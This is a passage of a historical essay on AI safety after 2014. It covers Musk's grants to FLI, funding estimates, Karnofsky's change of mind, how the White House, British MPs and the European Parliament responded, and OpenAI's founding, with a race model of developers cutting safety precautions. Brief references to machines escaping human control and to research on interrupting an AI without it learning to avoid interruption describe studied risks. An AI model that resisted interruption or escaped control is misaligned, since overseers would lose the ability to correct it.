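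By far the largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a policy research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run together. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the grant would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI, and noted that this growth followed Bostrom's best-seller. More than a fifth of the money in the round went to a centre led by Bostrom, whose book had done much to bring the subject to Musk's attention.

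### Spending before and after

Before the wave, the two main institutes each spent about $1 million a year. FHI had a budget of about £700,000 in 2013, and MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014. MIRI had raised slightly more in 2013, but that total included about $525,000 from a single donor. Excluding that gift, its donations rose sharply in 2014, and the wave covered only part of that year.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) has the best estimates of the funding that followed. They cover organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and count money when it was spent, which could be long after a donor announced it.

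| Year | Estimated spending | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost all at MIRI and FHI |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Growth at MIRI, and the first researchers in companies |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | FLI's grants, and hiring at DeepMind and possibly OpenAI |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | New academic centres |

Musk's gift cannot explain the first doubling, because the estimate assumes that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015 while universities processed the money. The wave does seem to have contributed to MIRI's growth. Malo (2016), who reviewed the year for MIRI, wrote that it had run its most successful fundraiser so far and doubled its core research team. He attributed the rising interest to the response to *Superintelligence* and to the San Juan conference. However, MIRI's donors were already inclined to believe the argument, so their donations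 are little evidence of whether the publicity had persuaded anyone new.

The grants contributed more to the second doubling. The estimate assumes that grantees spent 37% of their money in 2016. If the grantees other than the Oxford–Cambridge centre had a little over $5 million between them, they spent about $2 million that year, which is more than half of the year's growth. Most of the rest came from companies, which were hiring during a deep learning boom and might have taken on some safety researchers anyway.

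The table probably exaggerates how much extra work people did. It counts each company researcher at $300,000 a year, many times what some non-profits paid. When several researchers left MIRI, FHI and FLI for DeepMind and OpenAI, estimated spending rose even though the same people were doing the work. The research groups were still very small at the end of 2016. MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google's other AI group, Google Brain, had about one each. However, the table leaves out computer scientists who worked on verification or transparency for reasons other than safety, some of whom may have done useful safety research without calling it that.

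A large, well-publicised gift can also put off other donors. Gaensbauer (2016), in *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, quoted a small donor, Topher Hallquist, who had become cautious about giving to such organisations "especially after Elon Musk's $10 million donation". Hallquist thought it was harder to find places that still needed money, and preferred to wait and see what Musk's donation achieved. Yet MIRI was budgeting for $1,825,000 and had plans for as much as $6 million a year. At the end of 2016 the blog Bayesian Investor reported that donations from MIRI's usual supporters had stagnated while money flowed to other organisations. It suggested that MIRI may once have gained from a sense that people who feared AI and people who promoted it were opposing tribes, and that donors may have felt less loyalty now that mainstream researchers had taken up the subject.

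These are remarks by two commentators, and nobody has measured the effect. Any donations withheld because of Musk's gift would reduce its benefit, but the estimates of total spending already reflect that loss. Even so, spending in 2016 was almost four times what it had been in 2014.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

A rise in spending after the wave does not prove that the wave caused it. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which Karnofsky wrote in 2016, is the clearest evidence that it did, because it gives his earlier opinion, his reasons for it and the events that undermined those reasons.

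Karnofsky first heard MIRI's argument in 2007. He found it interesting and could see the logic, but he did not feel qualified to judge it, so he looked at who endorsed it. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise did. He inferred that the experts had strong counterarguments and hadn't bothered to write them down. By 2012 he thought he had found the most likely counterargument, which he published as part of a long critique of MIRI. He objected that MIRI assumed advanced AI would be an agent, which chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal, whereas people might build it as a tool, which supplies information and leaves the decisions to them.

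His confidence had begun to weaken before the wave. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues had no concrete reason for dismissing MIRI's worries, and were uninterested or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed them. His staff started a short investigation in January 2014. In June, a month before *Superintelligence* came out, he wrote that researchers were probably neglecting something they could usefully work on, and that if so he hoped to make it a priority.

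Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's book before publication. He thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully, and says he would have "strongly predicted" that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. But public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Friends in the field told Karnofsky that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues could not have rejected them years earlier for good reasons. Karnofsky read the critics and found them unconvincing. None of the AI researchers among them used his own distinction between tools and agents, so it could not be the unstated objection that had kept experts away from MIRI.

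The open letter and his colleagues' reports from the San Juan conference convinced him that the strong unspoken counterarguments he had imagined did not exist, although he thought the letter was too broad to be an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He now attributed the experts' silence to there being no experts on the subject. The danger combined technical and social questions, did not belong to any branch of computer science and had no bearing on the problems researchers faced at work, so nobody had a professional reason to study it.

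Karnofsky's account is better evidence than Musk's press release or Soares's memories of San Juan. He had criticised MIRI in public, so changing his mind meant admitting a mistake. He also explained that he changed his mind because people he expected to have good objections did not produce any. Hindsight may have made the story clearer than it was at the time, since he recorded his prediction about the book only after the prediction had failed. But in March 2015, two months after the conference, Open Philanthropy had already published a post calling the event "a major update".

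Karnofsky's account also shows a benefit of publicity that the advocates of quiet work had not considered. He could not judge the sceptics' case until they stated it, and they had little reason to answer an obscure institute. A best-seller and a run of celebrity warnings gave them a reason. Rodney Brooks, Jaron Lanier and others wrote in annoyance in November 2014 and supplied the counterarguments he had been waiting for. Open Philanthropy later cited the Edge discussion as broadly representative of the case against worrying. The essays that look most like a backlash therefore helped to persuade a major funder. Private meetings with sympathetic researchers would have been less convincing, because critics who were not there might have had stronger arguments.

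Publicity still explains only part of the change. The conference, which Karnofsky called another major update, was quiet work. He also gave reasons unrelated to the publicity or the conference. As he learned more about deep learning, he realised how hard it was to see why such a system reached its conclusions, which weakened his hope that transparent tools could be built. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, seemed easier to use for building agents than for building tools. MIRI had become better run. He had also grown more willing to back risky long-term projects, and had a higher opinion of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, many of whom took AI risk seriously.

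Open Philanthropy also did not act immediately. In March 2015, it still ranked biosecurity first among global catastrophic risks and placed AI in a second group with geoengineering and solar storms. It was unsure what remained for another donor to do after Musk's gift, and Karnofsky feared that whatever had convinced him had convinced everybody else too. During 2015, he came to expect advanced AI much sooner. By May 2016, he thought there was at least a 10% chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within twenty years. Musk was by then concentrating on OpenAI, and no other private donor of similar size had appeared, so Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. Most likely, the wave removed Karnofsky's main reason for holding back, and technical progress then made the subject seem urgent.

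Open Philanthropy had far more money than MIRI's usual donors. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the philanthropy press, traced that money to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and called the group's award to Russell its largest in the field so far. The award, made in August 2016, was $5,555,550 over five years for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, almost as much as FLI's entire first round of grants.

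### Which grants would have happened anyway

The Berkeley centre is the best example of something that would not have existed without new money. Russell was already worried about AI before the wave, since he had co-written the newspaper article that began it. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) lists his other support as about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the American military research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. But he had already committed most of this money or soon would. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial extra funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other likely donor.

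Its staff gave the centre only a 50% chance of spending at least $2 million a year within two years while also earning a reasonably good reputation. They were evidently satisfied, because they renewed the grant in January 2021 with $11,955,246 for another five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). If Karnofsky's account of his own reasoning is right, some of the credit for the centre belongs to the wave.

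It is less clear what would have happened to the 37 projects of 2015 without the competition. In April 2017, after a year and a half of work on the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed them and sorted many of them by how promising they were and whether they had needed the competition.

| Group | Projects | Would they have gone ahead without the competition? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No judgement given |
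| Promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have paid for them | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and organisations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely, in a similar form |
| Training in reasoning skills | 2 | No judgement given |

If no project belongs to two groups, the groups total 29 projects, and the staff did not describe the other eight. The eight effective altruism projects would probably have gone ahead in some form anyway, as would anywhere from none to all of the six policy projects, which makes eight to fourteen of the 37. Adding the eight undescribed projects raises the upper figure to 22, or 59%. The share of projects that needed money from Musk or Open Philanthropy therefore ranges from about two-fifths on the most pessimistic reading to about four-fifths on the most generous.

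Open Philanthropy's own contribution is just as hard to isolate. About eight projects were below the cut-off for funding when it decided to add its $1,186,000. In 2015 the staff thought it very unlikely that the panel would have funded these projects without this money. By 2017 they were less sure, because the panel might have funded some of them by trimming the other projects' budgets. After a year, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Amodei's advice also made a difference, at least for four winners that would probably have been eliminated in the first round if he had not argued for them.

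The people making these judgements were close to the programme. The review relies heavily on the opinions of Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. GiveWell had disclosed in 2015 that it employed MIRI's former director and that MIRI's current director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Nobody hid these ties, and they were hard to avoid in such a small field, but they make the favourable verdicts less convincing than the admissions of doubt. Dewey had low confidence in the sorting because nobody had examined the projects in depth.

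The open letter also seems to have influenced at least one public funder. Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), contacted Russell partly because of it. Russell then argued for including language like FLI's in an NSF call for proposals on intelligent systems. Open Philanthropy thought the competition and its press coverage might also have contributed to a DARPA programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence. The NSF case is more interesting because a named official acted on a public document. But the letter was a sober document that came out of a closed meeting, so its influence is little evidence that the headlines about demons helped.

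### Whether the money diluted the field

FLI reported that by early 2017 its grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. That is a respectable amount of activity halfway through a three-year programme of about $7 million. But it is not evidence against dilution, because a professor who continued an old project under a new title would also publish papers and attend workshops, possibly more than a colleague who had started on an unfamiliar problem.

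The more relevant finding is a worry that Open Philanthropy's staff listed among the lessons of the grant. They had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that were nominally about safety but in practice continued work the researchers would have done anyway. This fits the definition of the feared dilution almost exactly, and the staff had helped to choose the projects and had little to gain from saying so. They named no offenders and gave no count, partly to protect reputations, so their account establishes that relabelling was a problem but not how large it was.

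The terms of the grants made relabelling more likely. Reviewers had advised that proposals for under $100,000 stood a better chance, and FLI passed this on to the finalists. Many three-year projects ended up with about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. It is hard to start a new line of research with that much money. Adding a safety question to a project that already has students and equipment is much easier, and it may be the only sensible way for an honest researcher to use such a grant.

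Some strong applicants from leading institutions also withdrew between the two rounds. GiveWell suspected that the small budgets and long application forms had put them off, and that this might be one reason why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. That gap mattered because deep learning produced most of the progress that followed. Too little money per project may therefore have driven away some of the right people, whereas dilution usually means that money draws in the wrong ones.

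Outsiders would have trouble telling relabelled work from real safety research. Alex Aiken's project at Stanford, for example, aimed to build software that reasons about probabilities and to prove mathematically that it does so correctly. Russell and colleagues had listed verification as one of the four parts of technical safety research, so the project fit FLI's request, though someone who cared only about superintelligence might call it ordinary software verification. FLI wanted to bring mainstream computer science into the field, and its invitation was broad enough that much existing work qualified.

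The eight effective altruism projects addressed the field's central problems, and their researchers would probably have done similar work without the competition. Funding them may have been a poor use of Musk's money, since somebody else might have supported the research, but it did not dilute the field. Only the relabelled projects would have both used the money poorly and diluted the field, and they presumably came mostly from the university newcomers whom the programme existed to attract.

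At least one newcomer seems to have moved closer to the field's own questions. In 2015 Stefano Ermon of Stanford received a grant for methods that let self-driving cars and similar machines reason about uncertainty with guaranteed accuracy, a project that would have made sense without Bostrom's arguments. In 2018 he won a second grant, for work on value alignment. He might have been adapting his title to the funder again, but the second topic was much further from ordinary engineering than the first, and someone who only wanted money could have found it more easily elsewhere.

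There is little sign that the competition brought in the kind of enthusiast Muehlhauser had complained about. Expert reviewers turned away most applicants, and the winners were largely established academics or people already known in the field. Peer review is good at excluding incompetent applicants, but less useful for screening out capable researchers with good projects that have little to do with safety.

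FLI became more selective when it spent the next part of Musk's gift. In *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018), co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna said that the first round had supported a diverse set of topics, while the second would concentrate on the safety of general AI and on strategy. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million, and FLI gave ten of them $2 million. Both sums were well below those of 2015, which is unsurprising, since less money was on offer and fewer researchers could claim that their work fitted. The grants were also larger, most of them $200,000 or more, which made it easier for winners to start something new.

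The fear of dilution was partly right, because the money attracted some work that had little to do with the field's problems, and the funders noticed this within two years. But the 2017 review also identified nine promising projects that probably needed the competition and four others that seemed especially useful for building the field, so most of what the money bought was not relabelled work. Those projects were worth some waste to a field with two institutes and fewer than five full-time alignment researchers.

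## How governments responded

Politicians could do more lasting damage by passing a bad law than donors could by wasting money on relabelled research. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001 that any rules Congress wrote for AI would be unworkable. In October 2014, Musk publicly called for regulatory oversight. By early 2017, American officials, British MPs and the European Parliament had considered whether machines might one day surpass people, but none had adopted a binding rule about it.

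### How publicity could lead to bad rules

Karnofsky gave the fullest account of this danger in 2016. He warned that publicizing AI risk might lead journalists to write simplistic or inaccurate stories, and he believed this had already happened to some degree. Those stories could make governments more likely to regulate AI too early or in harmful ways. AI researchers who opposed the regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. He thought the mere belief that safety advocates had made regulation more likely could be enough to cause this hostility.

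Karnofsky expected regulation to do harm because he thought the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did a lot of good. Rules could slow useful products or drive research underground or abroad. He did not explain why inaccurate stories would lead to regulation, but presumably frightened voters would put pressure on politicians. The polls of 2015 and 2016 show little sign of such pressure, since many people were worried but few acted on their worries.

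He did not conclude that everyone should keep quiet. AI risk had already received so much attention, some of it exaggerated, that he considered premature intervention "already a live risk", and silence from one funder would not remove that risk. So he was interested in paying for credible public analysis of when regulation would make sense, even if the analysts only argued against it for the foreseeable future. But he worried that people paid to study the misuse of AI would want to attract attention to their subject, which would make bad rules more likely.

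His colleagues at GiveWell had reached a similar view a year earlier. When they explained their grant to FLI in August 2015, they accepted that any work on AI risk might encourage counterproductive regulation, but on balance they expected this grant and similar work to make such regulation less likely. Both judgements came from people who wanted to fund the field, so it matters what officials did and whose advice they took.

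### What the White House concluded

Galanos's chronology of celebrity warnings also traces their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos objected that AI experts were largely absent from these debates and recommended that policymakers include them. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with 25 British AI specialists, again argued that public figures without technical knowledge had shaped policy. But Galanos also found that governments had come to treat AI as a narrow technical field that had little to do with replicating human intelligence. Officials apparently heard the warnings but did not change how they understood AI.

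In 2016 the White House co-hosted five public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and received 161 responses to a request for comments. It published its conclusions that October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The report described how machines might improve themselves until people lost control or died out. It noted that "some influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to these fears, and concluded that the fears "should have little impact on current policy".

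The Council argued that for the next several years the government should follow almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund research on more capable systems. It agreed with experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away.

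Most people who sent comments thought broad rules for AI research or practice would be a mistake. The Council preferred to adapt existing rules for products such as cars and aircraft. Its main example of a new binding rule came from the aviation regulator, which in August 2016 had allowed widespread commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, provided they flew in daylight and within the operator's sight. This rule mostly gave businesses more freedom and had no connection with Bostrom's arguments.

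The Council's most specific proposal on general AI was to watch for signs that it was approaching. It had asked researchers what the government should look for. Some suggested systems that could handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that did all the routine housework as well as a person. Others suggested a single method replacing several specialised ones. A third group suggested progress on technical problems, such as getting a program that has learned to translate English into Spanish to use that knowledge on Chinese and French. The Council wanted a subcommittee to report on such milestones to senior officials, and wanted companies to tell the government when they expected to reach one. It also cited the San Juan conference as an attempt to forecast the field's future.

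MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the outcome "very promising", mainly because the Council had recommended research on longer-term capabilities. Bill Hibbard, who had argued in a 2003 debate with Yudkowsky that only regulation could make AI safe, objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that officials had compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He suspected that the officials knew this and had played down AI's importance to avoid alarming the public.

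In 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had met President Obama in 2015 and "just wanted to warn him about AI". According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether anyone else had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety. Musk was describing an eleven-year-old conversation in a trial where he wanted to appear as a defender of safety, so his word alone is weak evidence. Even if his account is accurate, Obama's officials decided in 2016 that such fears should barely affect policy.

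### What British MPs concluded

The UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016, which is also the date on the White House report. It quotes Hawking and his co-authors on the danger of dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. But the MPs said they started their inquiry because the government had been unable to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when they asked for one.

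The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), from a hearing in May, lists a joint submission from FLI, the Oxford and Cambridge institutes and the Global Priorities Project. These groups suggested a commission like Mary Warnock's, which examined the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s. The MPs recommended something similar, a standing commission to identify principles for AI, advise the government and encourage public discussion. They thought it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations". Their list of issues needing continuing attention covered verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety, but not superintelligence.

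Galanos's complaint that experts were absent doesn't fit this inquiry well, though it is more convincing about the newspapers. The MPs heard from AI professors, received evidence from AAAI and visited DeepMind. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* within months of its publication, as well as work by DeepMind and Oxford on interrupting an AI system without teaching it to avoid interruption.

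The evidence also complicates Karnofsky's assumption that regulation would turn researchers against safety work. The trade association techUK warned that too much regulation could stifle innovation, as he would have expected. But Innovate UK, a government agency that funds new technology, reported a "genuine request from researchers and industries" for legal and ethical rules, so they could plan around them. A manager at the robotics company ABB complained that standards were not keeping up with the technology. Bad rules might well have provoked a backlash, but at least some people building robots wanted rules.

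The weapons letter of July 2015 called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, the most specific legal demand of the wave. Four months later, at a United Nations meeting on such weapons, the British government said it was not convinced that new guidelines or legislation would be useful, because existing humanitarian law already covered all weapons. Thousands of researchers had signed the letter, so it was a good test of whether publicity could quickly produce rules.

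### The European Parliament and robots

The European Parliament went furthest. Its Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group in 2015 to draw up civil law rules for robots, according to the Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*. The group's draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, was ready on 31 May 2016. It warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and threaten humanity's ability "to ensure the survival of the species". Neither the American officials nor the British MPs had endorsed such a warning.

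Members of the European Parliament toned down the wording before they voted. Parltrack (2016), a website that follows the Parliament's work, reproduces an amendment from October. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017, contains the final wording.

| Version | When AI might surpass people | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, May 2016 | Within a few decades | Loss of control and a threat to human survival, if people do not prepare |
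| Proposed amendment, October 2016 | Within a few decades | The same dangers "at some future point", if people do not monitor AI closely |
| Adopted text, February 2017 | In the long term | No danger stated |

The resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. Members mainly wanted to settle who should pay when a robot causes damage. Existing law could hold a manufacturer, owner or user responsible if that person could have foreseen the harm. But even a robot of very limited intelligence could learn from its own experience and do something nobody could have foreseen, and the victim might then have no one to sue.

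Members also asked for a register of advanced robots and for the European Commission to consider a specialist agency. They wanted people to keep control of intelligent machines at all times, and advanced robots to carry a "black box" recording the reasons for their decisions. The final text dropped the draft's mention of human survival but called for research into possible long-term risks. The matching paragraph of the draft had asked for research with results that officials could check in the short term. None of this was binding. Only the Commission can propose European laws, so the Parliament was asking it to write a directive.

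The warnings probably influenced the draft's language, since it mentioned human survival within two years of Hawking's and Musk's remarks. They are less likely to have caused the project itself. The draft cited rising robot sales, a tripling of patent applications in ten years and the risk that European companies would have to follow standards set elsewhere. Any of these could have led legislators to consider liability.

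### Calls for safety research

The open letter of January 2015 asked for research, and American agencies had begun to encourage some of it before the White House finished its report. Partly thanks to the open letter, Russell had influenced the NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) of 28 August, which called for proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. The call covered ways to measure a system's uncertainty, diagnose and repair its faults, keep it behaving properly after release, and change its behaviour when it did something unexpected. Applicants could also study systems that modify themselves, a subject MIRI had worked on for years.

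The NSF said that the call was not a special competition or a new programme, and that proposals would compete with all others for the existing budget. The call's main effect was to show computer scientists that safety questions were a legitimate part of their field. Some may have needed that reassurance, but the NSF also said that interest in these topics was already growing among the researchers it funded.

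The link between the publicity and DARPA's programme on explainable AI is only a guess, and there is a simpler explanation. The White House and the British MPs both treated the opacity of deep learning systems as a practical problem, and a military that wanted to use such systems would have needed them to be explainable whether or not Musk had warned the public about AI.

Open Philanthropy instead concluded from the two cases that academics such as Russell might have more influence over what government agencies fund than it had thought. Russell's conversations with the NSF were quiet work, but the agency might not have contacted him without a public letter.

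### The Luddite award

The warnings also drew political opposition. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives an annual Luddite Award for what it considers the year's worst ideas and policies against technology. In December 2015 it published ten nominees, including "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse and, as a separate entry, campaigners against killer robots (ITIF 2015). The AI "alarmists" won the public vote with 27 per cent.

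ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, admitted that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites, but he argued in the announcement by ITIF (2016) that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, which erodes support for AI research and use. He feared a loss of investment more than a bad law, but his reasoning about how alarm affects politicians was close to Karnofsky's. At least in the United States, his prediction was wrong. The White House estimated that federal spending on unclassified AI research would rise from about $1.1 billion in 2015 to $1.2 billion in 2016, and its advisers wanted it to rise further. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economic adviser, said his biggest worry about AI was not having enough of it.

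Atkinson's criticism was also narrower than the prize suggests. He praised Musk for investing in AI research, "including research to ensure that AI is safe", and objected only to his inflammatory remarks. So in early 2016, even a lobby for faster innovation did not oppose safety research.

### Whether the fear was mistaken

The fear that binding rules would quickly follow the headlines did not come true. The nearest thing to an exception is the European data protection law of 2016, which the MPs expected would let people ask for an explanation of an automated decision about them. But the Commission had proposed that law in 2012, and it deals with privacy. The European Union did not adopt a general AI law until 2024, and American legislators were still proposing bills on the most advanced systems in 2026, too late for either to be a hasty reaction to what Musk said in 2014.

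However, governments legislate slowly, so a few years without new rules is fairly weak evidence. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that publicity of this kind tends to produce premature rules. If it does, there might still be a 60% chance of seeing none by early 2017, compared with 95% if it doesn't. With these illustrative figures, the absence of rules lowers the probability from 50% to about 39%.

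The official documents are better evidence because they give reasons. American officials described the danger of superintelligence and decided it was too remote to affect policy. British MPs quoted Hawking and then concentrated on other problems, and European legislators removed the most alarming sentence from their resolution. All of them had heard the warnings and were not convinced they needed to act. These responses refute the idea that a few frightening remarks from famous people are enough to rush governments into action, but they do not show what a government would do if it believed superintelligence was close.

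It also means the later steps in Karnofsky's argument remain untested. Exaggerated stories did appear, but they led to no rules for researchers to resent. Yudkowsky's prediction about Congress is also untested.

Events are at least consistent with GiveWell's expectation that careful work would reduce the danger of bad rules. When MPs asked for advice, the safety institutes were ready to give it and recommended a commission of inquiry. But techUK and most people who wrote to the White House also opposed broad regulation, for commercial or practical reasons. Officials would probably have reached the same conclusion without the institutes.

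Whether this caution delayed useful policy depends largely on whether the White House was right that the same policies were best with or without a danger from superintelligence. That is plausible if general AI is many decades away. Obama's advisers thought it very unlikely within twenty years, and AI has since advanced much faster than they expected. If they had expected general AI sooner, they would have had a reason to require companies to report their progress rather than only encourage them to. The British MPs recognised the general problem, writing that policymakers tend to examine new technologies too late to have much influence over them.

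It is hard to name a rule on superintelligence that would have worked in 2016. Researchers could not agree on which milestones mattered, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had only just described some of the basic difficulties in testable form. A detailed law would probably have regulated the wrong things. Governments could more usefully have hired technical staff and started collecting information, as the White House recommended, since both take years and restrict no one.

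The fear of premature regulation may have slowed this kind of preparation. Karnofsky wanted more institutions to study AI policy, but he was wary of funding them because their work might attract the wrong sort of attention. How much policy research this wariness prevented is unknown, but very few other organisations had the money to fund it.

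## Whether the warnings helped start a race

Most officials who heard the warnings carried on as before. But by the end of 2015 Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had both issued warnings, had founded a laboratory, OpenAI, to build the technology themselves. OpenAI is the main evidence that the warnings helped start a race. Whether the publicity led to its founding is a separate question from whether OpenAI made AI more dangerous.

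### Why one more developer could matter

Bostrom had studied the danger of extra competitors before his book made him famous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team is given a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

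Winning with a working AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but it adds some risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same level:

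safety = μ ÷ (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, and safety cannot go above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the level of safety.

If μ is 2 and enmity is 1, the formula gives a safety level of 1 for two teams, so there is no risk. A third team lowers the safety level to two-thirds, so there is a one-in-three chance of disaster.

A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point (0.01 ÷ 2), however many rivals it has. Its AI then has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but this leaves the team worse off only in the cases where it would have won anyway. With two teams, that is half the time, so the expected loss is also half a point and the team gains nothing. With three teams, it is a third of the time, so the expected loss is only a third of a point and the team benefits from cutting corners. All three teams keep cutting until safety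 has fallen to two-thirds, when winning is worth so much less that the gain and the loss are equal.

Lower enmity removes the problem in this example. At an enmity of 0.5, three teams would all choose complete safety.

Information has a less obvious effect. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for the same example, with μ at 2 and enmity at 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
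|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 53% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team's capability is public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. If the second team is 0.1 points behind, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

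These results have exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. If skill matters a lot, adding teams that know only their own capability can reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

The model assumes that every team understands the danger, so it cannot show whether Hawking's and Musk's warnings made developers more careful. The only information it covers is about capability, which the warnings did not reveal. It also omits timing, although a race that produces AI sooner leaves less time for safety research. It does show how warnings could do harm by bringing in new competitors or by making existing ones distrust each other more.

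### From a blog post to a laboratory

Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, when he wrote two blog posts about AI in early 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He did not expect such a machine to hate people, but wrote that it might remove us as casually as we wash bacteria off our hands. He called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic.

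In the second post in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman noted that people had recently been discussing the dangers of machine intelligence a lot but had said little about what to do. He asked governments to fund safety research and regulate development. Companies would regularly show officials what their systems could do, and beyond a certain point they would have to work on computers cut off from any network and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He already thought it mattered who built the first such machine, though he did not mention founding a laboratory.

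Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of his posts, including Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and, especially, Dario Amodei. People who had been doing quiet work on AI risk helped him with the argument in these public posts.

Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world while the researchers earned start-up-style pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

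Altman's argument has a gap. Even if nobody can stop AI, one more builder improves matters only if it is likely to finish first and would behave better than Google. A newcomer that fails to win still puts pressure on the others, which is the effect the race model describes. Altman was thinking about who would win and apparently did not consider how an extra competitor would affect everyone's precautions.

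In early June, Sam Altman told a conference audience that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015) reported this for FLI in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, along with Altman's remark that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. Seven to ten people would start work on "the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the project: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants. Altman also mentioned a "regulation letter", apparently a public call for AI regulation. He had asked governments to act a few months earlier, but he now wanted to wait until the laboratory was under way before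 releasing the letter, and he offered to leave Musk's name off it. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

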